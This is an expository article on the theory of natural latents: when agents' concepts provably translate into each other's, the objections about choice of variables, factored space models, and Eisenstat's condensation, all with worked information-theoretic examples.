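He argued that a minimal latent can contain only redundant information. With two variables, X₁ can serve as a latent because the variables are independent once X₁ is known. The information in Λ* must therefore be available from X₁. X₂ can serve as a latent for the same reason, so the information must also be available from X₂.

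With more variables, any list of all but one of them can serve as a latent, because once you know every variable on the list, they give you no new information about the one you left out. The information in Λ* must therefore be available from the remaining variables, whichever one you leave out. Redrawing the omitted variable doesn't change what you know about Λ*, so Λ* survives redrawing and is a function of the redundant information.

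Chan, Lang and Jenner considered this argument informal. As of 2023, nobody had defined exactly what the redraws converge to or proved that minimal latents exist in a wide range of realistic systems.

Some systems have no minimal latent. One example is the coin and the record that is wrong 10% of the time. A minimal latent could contain only information that you can get with certainty from either one alone. There is no such information, so the latent would have to be empty, but an empty latent doesn't work because the coin and the record are correlated.

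Wentworth's solution was to relax the condition for systems with infinitely many variables. Given the latent, any finite group of variables only has to be nearly independent of all but a finite number of the others. Two oaks can then have more in common than the general concept of a tree explains. He sketched an argument that a minimal latent of this kind exists if each variable interacts directly with only a limited number of neighbours. He expected one to exist more generally, but had no proof.

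### Two particles, two descriptions

Both definitions take the variables X₁, …, Xₙ as given. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that we have no theory of which variables to choose, and that the choice can completely change the summaries. They illustrated this with the positions of two particles.

Suppose that the particles are either both near +1 or both near −1, with equal probability. Their positions are

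X₁ = S + N₁ and X₂ = S + N₂.

S is the side the two particles are on, either +1 or −1. N₁ and N₂ are independent errors, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25. The particles appear on opposite sides only about 6 times in 100,000, so their positions share more than 0.999 bits of information.

Physicists often describe a pair of particles by its centre of mass C and the separation D. If the particles have equal masses, these are

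C = (X₁ + X₂)/2 = S + (N₁ + N₂)/2

D = X₁ − X₂ = N₁ − N₂.

The side cancels out of the separation. If two bell-curve errors are independent and have equal spread, their sum and difference are also independent. C and D therefore share no information, even though together they determine both positions exactly.

If you redraw the positions 100 times, the chance that the particles will have changed sides is less than 1%. Their side would eventually stop depending on where they started, but only after a great many redraws. If you instead redraw C and D once each, the new state is independent of the old one.

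The minimal latent also changes. For the two positions, it is approximately the side the particles are on, but for C and D it is empty because they are already independent.

You can get similar results without changing coordinates. A list of 100 independent coin flips contains no redundant information. If you list each flip twice, all 100 bits become redundant, because whenever you redraw one copy, the other restores it. Merging variables can remove redundancy. If you treat the coin and its accurate record as a single variable, no other variable can restore the result after you redraw that one.

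Merging variables can also make information easier to find. A single roll of a biased die provides very little information about the bias. A later essay, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, suggests splitting 1,000 rolls into two groups of 500 and treating each group as one variable. For a die close to fair, either group gives the probability of a six to within about 1.7 percentage points, so the two groups give roughly the same estimate of the bias.

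### Does physics supply the list?

Wentworth replied that the local structure of our universe strongly favors variables that each describe a small patch of space and time. It makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches, and an agent's senses won't normally deliver such mixtures.

You can still describe each patch in different ways, but this doesn't change how much information the patches share. For example, measuring a position in feet instead of metres tells you exactly as much about the neighbouring patches. To deal with copies, Wentworth suggested redrawing small groups of variables together. If you redraw both copies of a coin flip together, its value is lost, as it should be. But someone then has to choose the group size, and Chan, Lang and Jenner knew of no principled way to do this.

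Erik Jenner was tentatively sceptical. He thought it very reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, even though the centre of mass depends on every particle. He pointed out that many overlapping local changes can add up to a global one. For example, in a row of 1,000 particles of equal mass, we could replace the second position with the sum of the first two, then the third with the sum of the first three, and so on. Each step is reversible and combines only two neighbouring entries, but the last entry becomes the sum of all 1,000 positions, which is 1,000 times the centre of mass. A rule that allows every local change therefore needs some way to stop such changes from adding up to a global one.

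The centre of mass is a slightly odd counterexample, though, because it is a good summary of what the particles have in common. In the two-particle example, you can work out from it which side they are on. The redundancy disappears because the new description already puts the shared information in one variable. Wentworth could therefore require starting with local variables, and treat the centre of mass as a result of the theory instead of an input. This seems a reasonable defence for physical quantities like position and rotation.

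It works less well for categories. Lang asked where the variables come from when the abstraction is "pencil". If each variable is a pencil, someone has already decided which parts of the world are pencils. Dividing space into patches doesn't settle this, because most patches contain no pencil and some contain only part of one. Wentworth pairs his definitions with a clustering step that decides which chunks of the world count as trees or pencils, so different agents also have to get the same result from that step.

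Lang also worried that if the probabilities used for redrawing depend on the observer, the resulting abstractions might too. Redrawing a patch of a gear means predicting what it would be like from the other patches and prior knowledge of physics.

### Help from physics

Jess Riedel, a physicist, pointed out in the discussion that his field has a very similar problem. In quantum mechanics, the state of a large system is thought to split into *branches*, each of which looks like a separate classical course of events. Riedel tries to define these branches by looking for quantities recorded in many separate parts of space. He drew on *quantum Darwinism*, a theory developed by Wojciech Zurek and collaborators, in which redundant records help explain why different observers agree about the world. For example, light bouncing off a ball carries many records of the ball's position, so two people can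 each catch some of the light and agree on where the ball is.

Definitions of branches also depend on how you divide up the system. Riedel and several other researchers use spatial locality to choose the division, much as Wentworth does. They want the branches to stay the same under any operation within a single patch of space, but not under operations that mix patches. This gives Wentworth's reply some independent support, but physicists haven't settled the matter either. Riedel still treats finding a precise definition as an open problem in *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!* (2025).

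Riedel also suggested looking at *hydrodynamic variables*, such as the temperature and pressure in each region of a fluid. You can predict the future of these variables from them alone, at least statistically. This isn't possible for most variables, because they depend on many others that you aren't tracking.

This gives us another way to choose variables, by keeping the ones that predict themselves. On its own, the test is too easy to pass. The complete state of a fluid predicts its own future as well as anything can, and so does a variable that never changes. Another commenter quoted a proposal that also requires the variables to fit what we can observe. The proposal describes this second requirement as subjective, so observers with different instruments could end up with different variables.

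### Starting without any variables

Scott Garrabrant, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, had already run into the same problem in research on cause and effect. Standard methods can often infer from statistics alone which variables influence which others, but someone has to supply the variables first. In a talk, Garrabrant called starting with the variables already given "cheating". For example, a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason correctly about the wrong variables.

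Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, starts with just a set of possible states and considers every way of dividing it into variables. A *factorisation* is a list of variables for which each combination of values picks out exactly one state. Two coins have four possible states, which can be factorised in four ways:

- the first coin and the second coin
- the first coin and whether the coins match
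- the second coin and whether the coins match
- a single variable with four values.

The number of options grows very quickly. There are 1,681 factorisations of a set of eight states, and about 182 billion for sixteen.

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, developed this into a way of modelling data. In a factored space model, every variable is a function of independent sources of randomness, called factors. A single model can therefore include both the energies of individual gas particles and the temperature calculated from them, a combination that standard causal diagrams handle badly.

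Two variables are *structurally independent* if they depend on no factor in common. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this is true exactly when the variables are independent for every choice of the factors' probabilities. They also prove a version for independence given a third variable.

The two coins show why the choice of probabilities matters. If both coins are fair, knowing how the first one landed doesn't help you guess whether they match. But this depends on the exact probabilities. If the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, the coins match 51% of the time when the first is heads and 49% of the time when it is tails. The two coins remain independent of each other whatever their biases.

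Data can therefore rule out some ways of dividing up the world. When both coins are fair, all four factorisations give independent variables. If the first coin lands heads 52% of the time and the second 51%, only the pair of coins and the single variable with four values still do.

But this method can never rule out the single variable, since it has nothing to be independent of. Garrabrant and colleagues note that every distribution has a trivial model with one factor, and may have many other models. Some can include factors that nobody observes.

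The same problem arises with the two particles. The published theory covers only finite sets of states, but the idea also applies here. One model's factors are the side and the two errors, so the positions have the side in common. Another model's factors are the centre of mass and the separation, and these have nothing in common. Both models fit the data perfectly when the two errors have equal spread. If the spreads differed, the second model would be ruled out because its factors would no longer be independent.

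Factored space models therefore let us compare lists of variables, and sometimes reject one, but they don't identify a single correct list. They also require a set of distinct states, and an agent smaller than its world can't distinguish all of the world's states.

Wentworth's more recent work still takes the variables as given. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that agree on the probabilities of a set of observations, and ask when one agent's latents must be functions of the other's.

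## When is one agent's concept guaranteed to translate into another's?

An agent can be sure that one of its concepts translates into another agent's terms if two separate parts of the world each reveal the concept's value, and the other agent's model explains everything those two parts have in common. Wentworth and Lorell prove this for idealised agents that agree on their predictions. The guarantee weakens for an agent with too little memory to hold such a model, and disappears for an agent that stores nothing.

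### Same predictions, different concepts

Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of every combination of values, although they may disagree about everything else. Each uses a latent variable to explain what X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice wants to be sure that, whatever latent Bob uses, anyone who knew its value could work out the value of hers.

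Agreeing on predictions doesn't guarantee that two agents' concepts translate. W. V. O. Quine popularised the point that two theories can make the same testable predictions and still have completely different internal structures. Psychologists run into this problem when they explain test scores by a hidden factor such as general ability. In *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, Peeters (2026) treats the standard factor model as a minimal version of a generative neural network. The factor stays partly indeterminate even when you know how many factors there are and have settled the model's other arbitrary choices.

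For example, suppose ability follows a bell curve and two tests each have a correlation of 0.8 with it. Part of a person's ability can be predicted from the scores, and the remainder is independent of them. Alice's factor is the predictable part plus the remainder, and Bob's is the predictable part minus the remainder. Both factors have the same relationship to the scores, so both explain the scores perfectly, but the correlation between the factors is only 0.56. With 50 tests of the same quality, it would be about 0.98, because the remainder would be much smaller.

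Wentworth and Lorell deal with this by placing two conditions on a latent Λ, each with an error measured in bits:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know Λ. The error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information they still share.
- **Redundancy.** You can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. The errors are H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains in each case.

A latent that satisfies mediation is a *mediator*, and one that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*.

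Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of eight bits. Their first four bits always match, and the other four bits of each string are independent coin flips. The table gives the errors for several latents, including only the larger of the two redundancy errors for each.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 bits | 0 |
| Two of the shared bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| All four shared bits | 0 | 0 |
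| The whole of X₁ | 0 | 4 bits |

Only the four shared bits form a natural latent. Two of them alone are redundant but don't explain all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. The whole of X₁ explains all of it but includes four bits that can't be recovered from X₂.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem is that if Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′.

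In the exact case, you can calculate Λ′ from either X₁ or X₂, and the two answers always match. Once you know Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two answers are too. But independent answers can match every time only if neither can vary. For example, if each answer were "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10% of the time, they would disagree 18% of the time. So once you know Λ, only one value of Λ′ is possible.

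When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

To see why, start with someone who knows Λ and is unsure about Λ′. You can split their uncertainty into the part that seeing X₁ would remove and the part that it wouldn't:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁).

The part that remains after seeing X₁ is at most H(Λ′|X₁). For the other part, remember that Λ′ is nearly a function of X₂. X₁ therefore can't reveal much more about Λ′ than it reveals about X₂:

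I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₂).

Adding the two limits gives the result. Wentworth and Lorell prove the same result with diagrams. They draw arrows from Λ to X₁ and X₂, then attach one copy of Λ′ to each, and show that each attachment adds no more than its own redundancy error. They state the total as ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_red is the larger of the two redundancy errors.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, the 2024 essay that introduced this version of the definition, left open whether low entropy also means that you can usually guess the right value. It does if the latent is discrete, because a standard inequality shows that the error rate of your best guess is at most half the entropy in bits. If Bob's latent leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, he can guess hers correctly at least 95% of the time.

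### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent

If Alice's latent is natural, it is both a mediator and redundant. Every mediator determines a redundant latent, so hers is the smallest mediator, which Wentworth was looking for in 2022 when he defined minimal latents. It also determines every redundant latent, so none can contain more information than it does. If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other.

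The two latents are then the same only in the weak sense. Alice and Bob could label the four shared bits differently, or divide them into different concepts. Comparing several pairs of objects might sometimes settle how to divide the information. Suppose a gear drives a distant wheel through a chain of other gears, and sits in a warm metal housing. It shares its speed with the wheel and its temperature with the housing. The natural latent for the gear and the wheel would be the speed, or something equivalent like its square, and the natural latent for the gear and the housing would be the temperature, so neither would be the product of the two.

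Wentworth and Lorell hope scientists could use the theorem to check whether a concept will survive the next change of theory. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and its successor explains all the interactions between them, any natural latent over those parts must have a counterpart in the new theory. They also suggest that people who want to understand each other could reserve words for natural latents, though those people would still have to work out which words go with which parts of the world.

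### The converse

If Alice's latent is a mediator, redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob may use any mediator, and X₁ and X₂ are each mediators, as in Wentworth's argument about minimal latents. So Alice's latent has to be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone.

The approximate version works the same way. If no mediator of Bob's leaves more than ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then neither X₁ nor X₂ does, and her redundancy errors are at most ε. Alice's latent must be a mediator for the argument to work. Otherwise she could use a constant latent, which anyone can translate but which explains nothing.

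The converse depends on which latents Bob is free to use. An agent that explained what two trees have in common by memorising every detail of one of them would be very odd, and an agent smaller than its world might not have room to memorise that much. If real agents use only compact latents, some concepts that fail the redundancy condition might still translate. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that their conditions are the most general ones when we know nothing else about Bob.

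### Two batches of a thousand flips

In their worked example, Carol flips a biased coin. At first, she considers every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same for another 1,000 flips.

The coin's bias is an exact mediator, because the flips are independent once you know it. The first batch's median is nearly redundant, because you can calculate it exactly from that batch and predict it from the second batch with 0.058 bits of uncertainty. The theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within ε_med + 2ε_red = 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. If you track the two redundancy errors separately, the limit falls to 0.058 bits, because one of the errors is zero. Wentworth and Lorell leave this tighter bound as an exercise.

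They also check the number 0.058 with a rough argument. A batch of 1,000 flips measures the bias to within about 0.03, so Carol is in real doubt about the median only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That has a probability of about 6%, and her doubt is then roughly 1 bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

The true uncertainty is smaller than either limit. Someone who knew the bias exactly would have about 0.041 bits of uncertainty about the median and would guess it wrong a little over 1% of the time.

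Neither the bias nor the median is a natural latent, though. No finite number of flips reveals the exact bias, and the median leaves most of what the batches share unexplained. The table gives approximate errors for several latents that Carol could calculate from her first batch.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9 bits | 0 |
| The median | 2.9 bits | 0.06 bits |
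| The share of heads, sorted into ten equal ranges | 1.0 bits | 0.44 bits |
| The exact number of heads | 0 | 6.1 bits |

A more precise latent explains more of what the batches have in common, but it is harder to recover from the other batch. The best compromise of this kind uses about sixteen ranges, and its two errors add up to about 1.3 bits. More flips don't reduce this total. They would give a finer estimate of the bias from each batch, but the two estimates would always agree only partly on some further digits.

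Alice can still get a reliable translation by using a coarse concept, because Bob's mediator will determine her latent as long as her latent is redundant. If she uses ten ranges, her latent has 3.3 bits of entropy, and Bob's mediator would leave at most 0.44 bits of uncertainty about it. With a million flips per batch, it would leave about 0.014 bits.

### When exact natural latents exist

Redundancy requires a quantity that you can calculate from either part of the world, X₁ or X₂, so that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). This is a deterministic constraint like the ones in the Telephone theorem. Mediation requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given that quantity. An exact natural latent exists if and only if both conditions hold.

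The Even process, which produces runs of 1s whose length is always even, has an exact natural latent. Let X₁ be its past and X₂ its future. The number of 1s since the last 0 and the number before the next 0 add up to the length of a whole run, so both are odd or both are even. This parity can be found from either the past or the future alone, and it is all that the past reveals about the future. The golden mean process has no exact natural latent. Its causal state is a mediator between past and future, but knowing the future still leaves 2/3 of a bit of uncertainty about that state.

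You can picture the exact case as a table of probabilities, with the values of X₁ down the side and those of X₂ along the top. If an exact natural latent exists, you can reorder the rows and columns so that the table breaks into separate blocks with zeros everywhere else. The latent is the label of the block, and within a block X₁ and X₂ are independent. A little noise fills in the zeros and joins the blocks, which is why the coin and its unreliable record had no minimal latent.

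Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect the interesting cases to be approximate, and their main example is the temperature of a gas. A cubic millimetre of gas at room temperature and pressure contains about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ molecules. If the gas behaves like an ideal gas of single atoms, the average energy of those molecules gives the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. Temperatures calculated this way from two such cubes, in opposite corners of the container, would be the same to the nearest thousandth of a degree more than 99.8% of the time. Chaos makes nearly all the other details of the two cubes independent.

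As with the coin, rounding the temperature drops some digits. If you round to the nearest thousandth of a degree, the cubes still share about 7 bits of information about the dropped digits. That is more than a strict definition allows, but very little compared with the more than 10¹⁷ bits needed to describe either cube.

Wentworth and Lorell's other source of natural latents is a chain of events in which some details last and others fade quickly. In the earlier example, each step copied bit A perfectly, flipped bit B 10% of the time and flipped bit C once in 100,000 steps. If X₁ is the system and X₂ is the layer 20 steps away, the pair (A, C) is almost a perfect natural latent, with a mediation error of about 0.0001 bits and a redundancy error of about 0.003 bits. This partly answers the complaint that the Telephone theorem doesn't cover middle distances, because C counts as part of the abstraction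 even though it would vanish after a million steps.

### Agents that can't hold a mediator

Bob can be much smaller than his world and still benefit from the theorem, but he needs enough memory to store a mediator. Any mediator has to contain at least I(X₁;X₂) bits, since it accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share. If Bob has only R bits of memory, his mediation error is at least I(X₁;X₂) − R, and the upper limit on his uncertainty about Alice's latent rises by the same amount.

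With the eight-bit strings, Bob needs four bits of memory to hold a mediator. With three bits, his mediation error is at least 1 bit, and with two it is at least 2 bits. If he stores nothing, his latent is in effect constant. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen point out in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that a constant latent is perfectly redundant and has a mediation error of I(X₁;X₂), which is 4 bits here. Alice's latent has only 4 bits of entropy, so the theorem no longer guarantees Bob anything.

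Bob can also miss a whole concept if he is only slightly short of memory. Suppose he stores three of the four shared bits, so the theorem limits his uncertainty to 1 bit. If Alice's latent is all four bits, he knows three-quarters of it. But if her latent is just one of the bits, it might be the one he didn't store, and then he would know nothing about it.

The world of a thousand noisy copies is much easier for small agents. If you divide the cells into two halves of 500, the hidden bit is almost exactly a natural latent, and one bit of memory is enough to hold it. But an agent that stored a single cell instead of the majority value would have a mediation error of 0.469 bits and equal uncertainty about the majority.

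The theorem doesn't give Bob a reason to use a mediator, but a prediction task can. Suppose Bob sees X₁ and later has to predict X₂ from memory. If he predicts as well as he could with all of X₁ available, his memory must be a mediator, because the rest of X₁ wouldn't improve his prediction. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to favour the smallest mediator for this reason. They also expect systems that must cope with losing individual inputs to track redundant information. Both expectations are informal and apply only where a natural latent exists.

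### What Alice and Bob have to agree on

Wentworth and Lorell show that small errors in mediation and redundancy weaken the translation guarantee only by a limited amount. They prove nothing similar for small disagreements about predictions, and such a disagreement can make translation fail. Suppose Alice thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that X₁ and X₂ will both show the same random string of a million bits, and that otherwise both will be blank. Bob thinks they will always be blank. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001, but Alice's latent has an entropy of about 1,000 bits and Bob has nothing that corresponds to it.

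Requiring agents to make the same predictions is a serious restriction, because agents with different amounts of data or computing power often won't. But Alice and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. For example, a cook and a chemist can make the same predictions about two pans of hot water while disagreeing about most of chemistry.

An exact translation also still holds after new evidence about X₁ and X₂, because learning more can't create exceptions where none were possible, but an approximate translation may fail. For example, someone who knows the bias of Carol's coin can nearly always name the median, but not after hearing that the first batch was almost a tie.

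The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to divide the world into the same variables, so the objection about the choice of variables applies here too. If Alice described the two particles by their positions and Bob described them by their centre of mass and separation, the theorem wouldn't cover their case.

With more than two parts, redundancy becomes a very demanding condition. No single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" isn't redundant across atoms. Requiring only that the concept survive the loss of any one atom is far too weak, because you can lose a great many atoms and still recognise the dog. A compromise would be to require that a random 2% of the atoms reveal the concept. But some codes spread a message so that any 2% of the parts reveal it while no single part reveals anything, and a useful theorem would have to rule those out. Larger parts work better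 for dogs, since one hair can contain enough DNA to identify the species, but someone has to choose the parts.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem establishes only that a translation exists, and calculating it may be too hard for either agent.

### Latents with randomness of their own

Everything so far concerns latents that you can calculate from the observations, at least approximately. Wentworth and Lorell call these *deterministic* natural latents. Many models contain latents with more detail than the observations reveal, so they also have a looser definition. In a *stochastic* natural latent, each of X₁, X₂ and Λ mediates between the other two:

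- I(X₁;X₂|Λ) is close to zero.
- I(Λ;X₁|X₂) is close to zero.
- I(Λ;X₂|X₁) is close to zero.

Once you have seen X₁, you learn almost nothing more about Λ from seeing X₂, but you may still be unsure what Λ is.

A reader illustrated this with a foggy mirror and goose pimples. Both depend on the temperature, and once you know the temperature, neither helps you predict the other. Suppose also that once you've seen the mirror, checking your skin tells you nothing more about the temperature. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one, because you still don't know its exact value. A deterministic latent would record only whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror. Another reader pointed out that the example works only if goose pimples appear over nearly the same range.

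Stochastic latents give a weaker guarantee. Alice could add a private coin flip to the four shared bits, and Bob could add one of his own. Both would still have stochastic natural latents, but neither latent would determine the other. An earlier version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, from March 2025, had this problem, and they fixed it by switching to deterministic latents.

The switch would have no downside if every stochastic natural latent came with a deterministic one that was nearly as good. In the exact case, a deterministic one always exists, because the label of the block can serve as the latent. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof of the approximate case. They closed the bounty that August, when they published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists".

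Their proof began by resampling the latent from one observable, so that one of the redundancy conditions held exactly. Then they considered latents for which you can't reduce one of the three errors without increasing another. They argued that any two values of such a latent either give the same forecasts or never apply to the same observations. Merging the values that give the same forecasts would then leave a deterministic latent, with errors at most nine times as large.

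Harwood, who devised the pixel game, and Gillen spent about 20 hours working through the proof, hoping to improve its numbers, and found that one step was wrong. With Lorell's help, they showed that this step could increase the error without limit. The paper's theorems were unaffected because they cover deterministic latents directly, but it was no longer clear how many real models they applied to.

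Harwood and Gillen still believed the conjecture. For many small distributions, they compared the sum of the three errors for the best deterministic latent with the sum for the best stochastic one. The largest ratio they found was about 1.82 when both observables had two values, and about 1.79 when both had three. They nearly had a proof for two fair coins with any degree of correlation, but they had no promising method for the general case.

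They also found a simple upper limit on the error of the best deterministic latent. You can always use a constant, a copy of X₁ or a copy of X₂, so the lowest total error is at most the smallest of I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁). For a fair coin and a record that is wrong 10% of the time, the constant has an error of 0.531 bits and a copy has an error of 0.469 bits. A reader pointed out that this limit can be much higher than the lowest error actually achievable. In strings like the eight-bit ones above, all three quantities are 4 bits, yet there is a natural latent with no error.

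In August 2026 Lorell announced a new proof, produced with the help of large language models. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most C times that of any stochastic latent, where C is the same constant for every distribution. Another researcher, who had independently written the conjecture in Lean, confirmed that Lorell's proof established that version too.

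Lorell's value for C was 1,771, which is too large for most practical purposes. If a stochastic latent had a total error of 0.001 bits, the result would guarantee only that a deterministic latent exists with an error of up to about 1.8 bits. Other contributors soon reported that they had lowered C to 698 and then 96, which would reduce that limit to about 0.1 bits. They also reported that C can't be lower than about 1.95. Lorell expects the true value to be between 2 and 5. He hasn't written the proof out in prose because it is too messy, so it doesn't yet explain why the result is true.

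Wentworth and Lorell offered a second bounty for a proof of a bolder conjecture, that a largest approximately redundant latent always exists, even when no natural latent does. In 2026 Grisha Pochuev proposed a counterexample, and Wentworth is mostly convinced that it works.

### Looking for natural latents in data

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* also proposes finding natural latents in a dataset by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two, and then calculating the deterministic constraint that connects them. This is still mostly a proposal. Published work on natural latents consists almost entirely of theorems, numerical experiments on small made-up distributions, and informal examples like the gas.

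One difficulty with the method is that its result can depend on how the cells are grouped. In the world of noisy copies, two single cells share 0.32 bits of information and still share 0.09 bits once you know a third cell, so three single cells fail the test. Three groups of 100 cells pass easily, because any one group reveals the hidden bit and the other two then share almost no other information.

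But two groups of 100 cells have about 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, and no dataset is large enough to estimate a separate probability for each. A researcher would have to summarise each group before running the test, perhaps by counting its 1s. The count happens to be the right summary in this world, but finding the right one is most of the problem in an unfamiliar dataset.

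## How can concepts be organised when no single summary serves the whole world?

An agent can use several latents at once and attach each one to the group of observations it helps explain, as in Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025). Eisenstat proves that if two agents start with the same list of variables and both achieve perfect condensation, each agent's concepts can be translated into the other's. Few real cases allow perfect condensation, though.

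Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that some sets of variables have no natural latent, even approximately. Three coin flips are enough to show the problem. Let a, b and c be independent fair bits, and suppose an agent makes three observations:

X₁ = (a, b), X₂ = (b, c), X₃ = (c, a).

Each pair of observations shares one bit. A natural latent for all three would have to be readable from each observation alone. Anything you can read from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone depends only on b, and X₃ contains no information about b. So only a constant can be read from each of the three, and a constant explains none of what the observations share.

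You could relax the condition to require only that any two of the three observations reveal the latent. The full triple (a, b, c) then qualifies, but it describes this world completely rather than summarising it. The obvious solution is to use three small latents, where b explains what X₁ and X₂ share, c explains what X₂ and X₃ share, and a explains what X₃ and X₁ share.

### Notebooks and questions

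Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* turns this solution into a general method. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with an information desk. The clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions it helps answer. A guest asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimise the amount of text the clerk has to fetch, regardless of how much is stored.

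In the mathematical version, the answers to the questions are the given variables X₁, …, Xₙ. A notebook is a latent Λ_S, where S is the group of variables it helps to explain. You must be able to rebuild each variable from the latents whose groups include it. For a set of questions A, the cost is

score(A) = Σ H(Λ_S | every latent whose group contains S and more), summed over all S that overlap A.

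The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches a notebook also fetches every notebook that has all the same tags plus others. For example, a notebook on fluid mechanics doesn't need to contain an explanation of differential equations if a notebook with those additional tags already has one.

The clerk can work out the answers from the notebooks, so the score can't be lower than the entropy of the answers, H(X_A). A condensation is *perfect* if its score equals this minimum for every possible set of questions. The table gives the scores, in bits, for three ways of organising the three-bit world.

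| Arrangement | Any one question | Any two questions | All three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate notebook for each answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| One notebook containing a, b and c | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One notebook for each shared bit | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Lowest possible cost | 2 | 3 | 3 |

One notebook for each shared bit is a perfect condensation. Demski's follow-up, *Condensation and relevance* (2026), calls the advantage of condensation "local relevance", meaning that you can answer typical questions by retrieving a small part of what you know. Ordinary compression isn't designed for this, so you may have to unpack a whole compressed file to find one fact.

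The theory depends on guests asking several questions at once. If they always asked one at a time, separate notebooks would be no worse than shared ones, and the clerks would have no reason to notice that X₁ and X₂ have b in common.

### Why two perfect condensations agree

A clerk can overpay in two ways. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) shows that the excess cost of any set of questions is exactly the sum of two errors:

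- **Unneeded detail** is the uncertainty about the fetched notebooks that would remain if you knew only the answers. With everything in one notebook, a guest who asks for X₁ also pays for c.
- **Repetition** is any dependence between the fetched notebooks that more widely tagged notebooks don't account for. With separate notebooks, a guest who asks for X₁ and X₂ pays for b twice.

A perfect condensation has neither error. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains that this means you can work out each latent from any single variable in its group, and that the latents are independent except through their dependence on latents with larger groups.

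The concept at S here means the latent whose group is S, together with all the latents whose groups contain S. By Eisenstat's agreement theorem, if Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same variables, each one's concept at S determines the other's.

The proof starts with the group {1, 2}, where you can work out Alice's concept from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Bob's notebooks tagged 1 let you rebuild X₁, and those tagged 2 let you rebuild X₂, so you can work out Alice's concept from either pile. The piles are independent once you know the notebooks they share, which make up Bob's concept at {1, 2}. Given that concept, the two answers are independent but always match, so neither can vary, as in the proof for natural latents. Bob's concept therefore determines Alice's. For larger groups, you repeat the argument, adding one variable at a time.

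In the three-bit world, the latent for the whole group {1, 2, 3} must be constant, so the latent for {1, 2} must be b, up to relabelling, and the latents for the other two pairs must be c and a. A single summary can't establish this division. If Alice and Bob each stored the full triple in one notebook, Alice could divide it into a, b and c, while Bob could divide it into a, c and a bit recording whether a and b match. Condensation rules out Bob's division because, if he replaced b with his matching bit in the notebook for {1, 2}, he could no longer rebuild X₂ from the notebooks tagged 2.

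The theorem doesn't always fix every latent separately. In an example from Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026), a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The perfect arrangement has one bit for the topic, tagged with all three words, and one bit for each word. Retrieving any two words takes 3 bits, compared with 4 if each word's notebook held the full word. If you left the first word off the topic's tags, the first word's notebook would have to hold the full word, and retrieving the first two words would take 4 bits again.

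Alice and Bob must both have the topic, but they can encode the further bits differently. Alice might use 0 for "cat" and "hammer", while Bob uses 0 for "cat" and "saw". Neither can translate the other's bit without knowing the topic. The concept at each word includes the topic, so the theorem holds, but some smaller pieces have meaning only when combined with the larger ones.

Here the topic is also a natural latent for the three words. Gillen and Chiang show that you can turn any natural latent into a condensation by tagging it with every variable and putting the remaining detail in single-tag notebooks. This at most doubles the error. The agreement theorem for natural latents is therefore a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

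### When the scores aren't perfect

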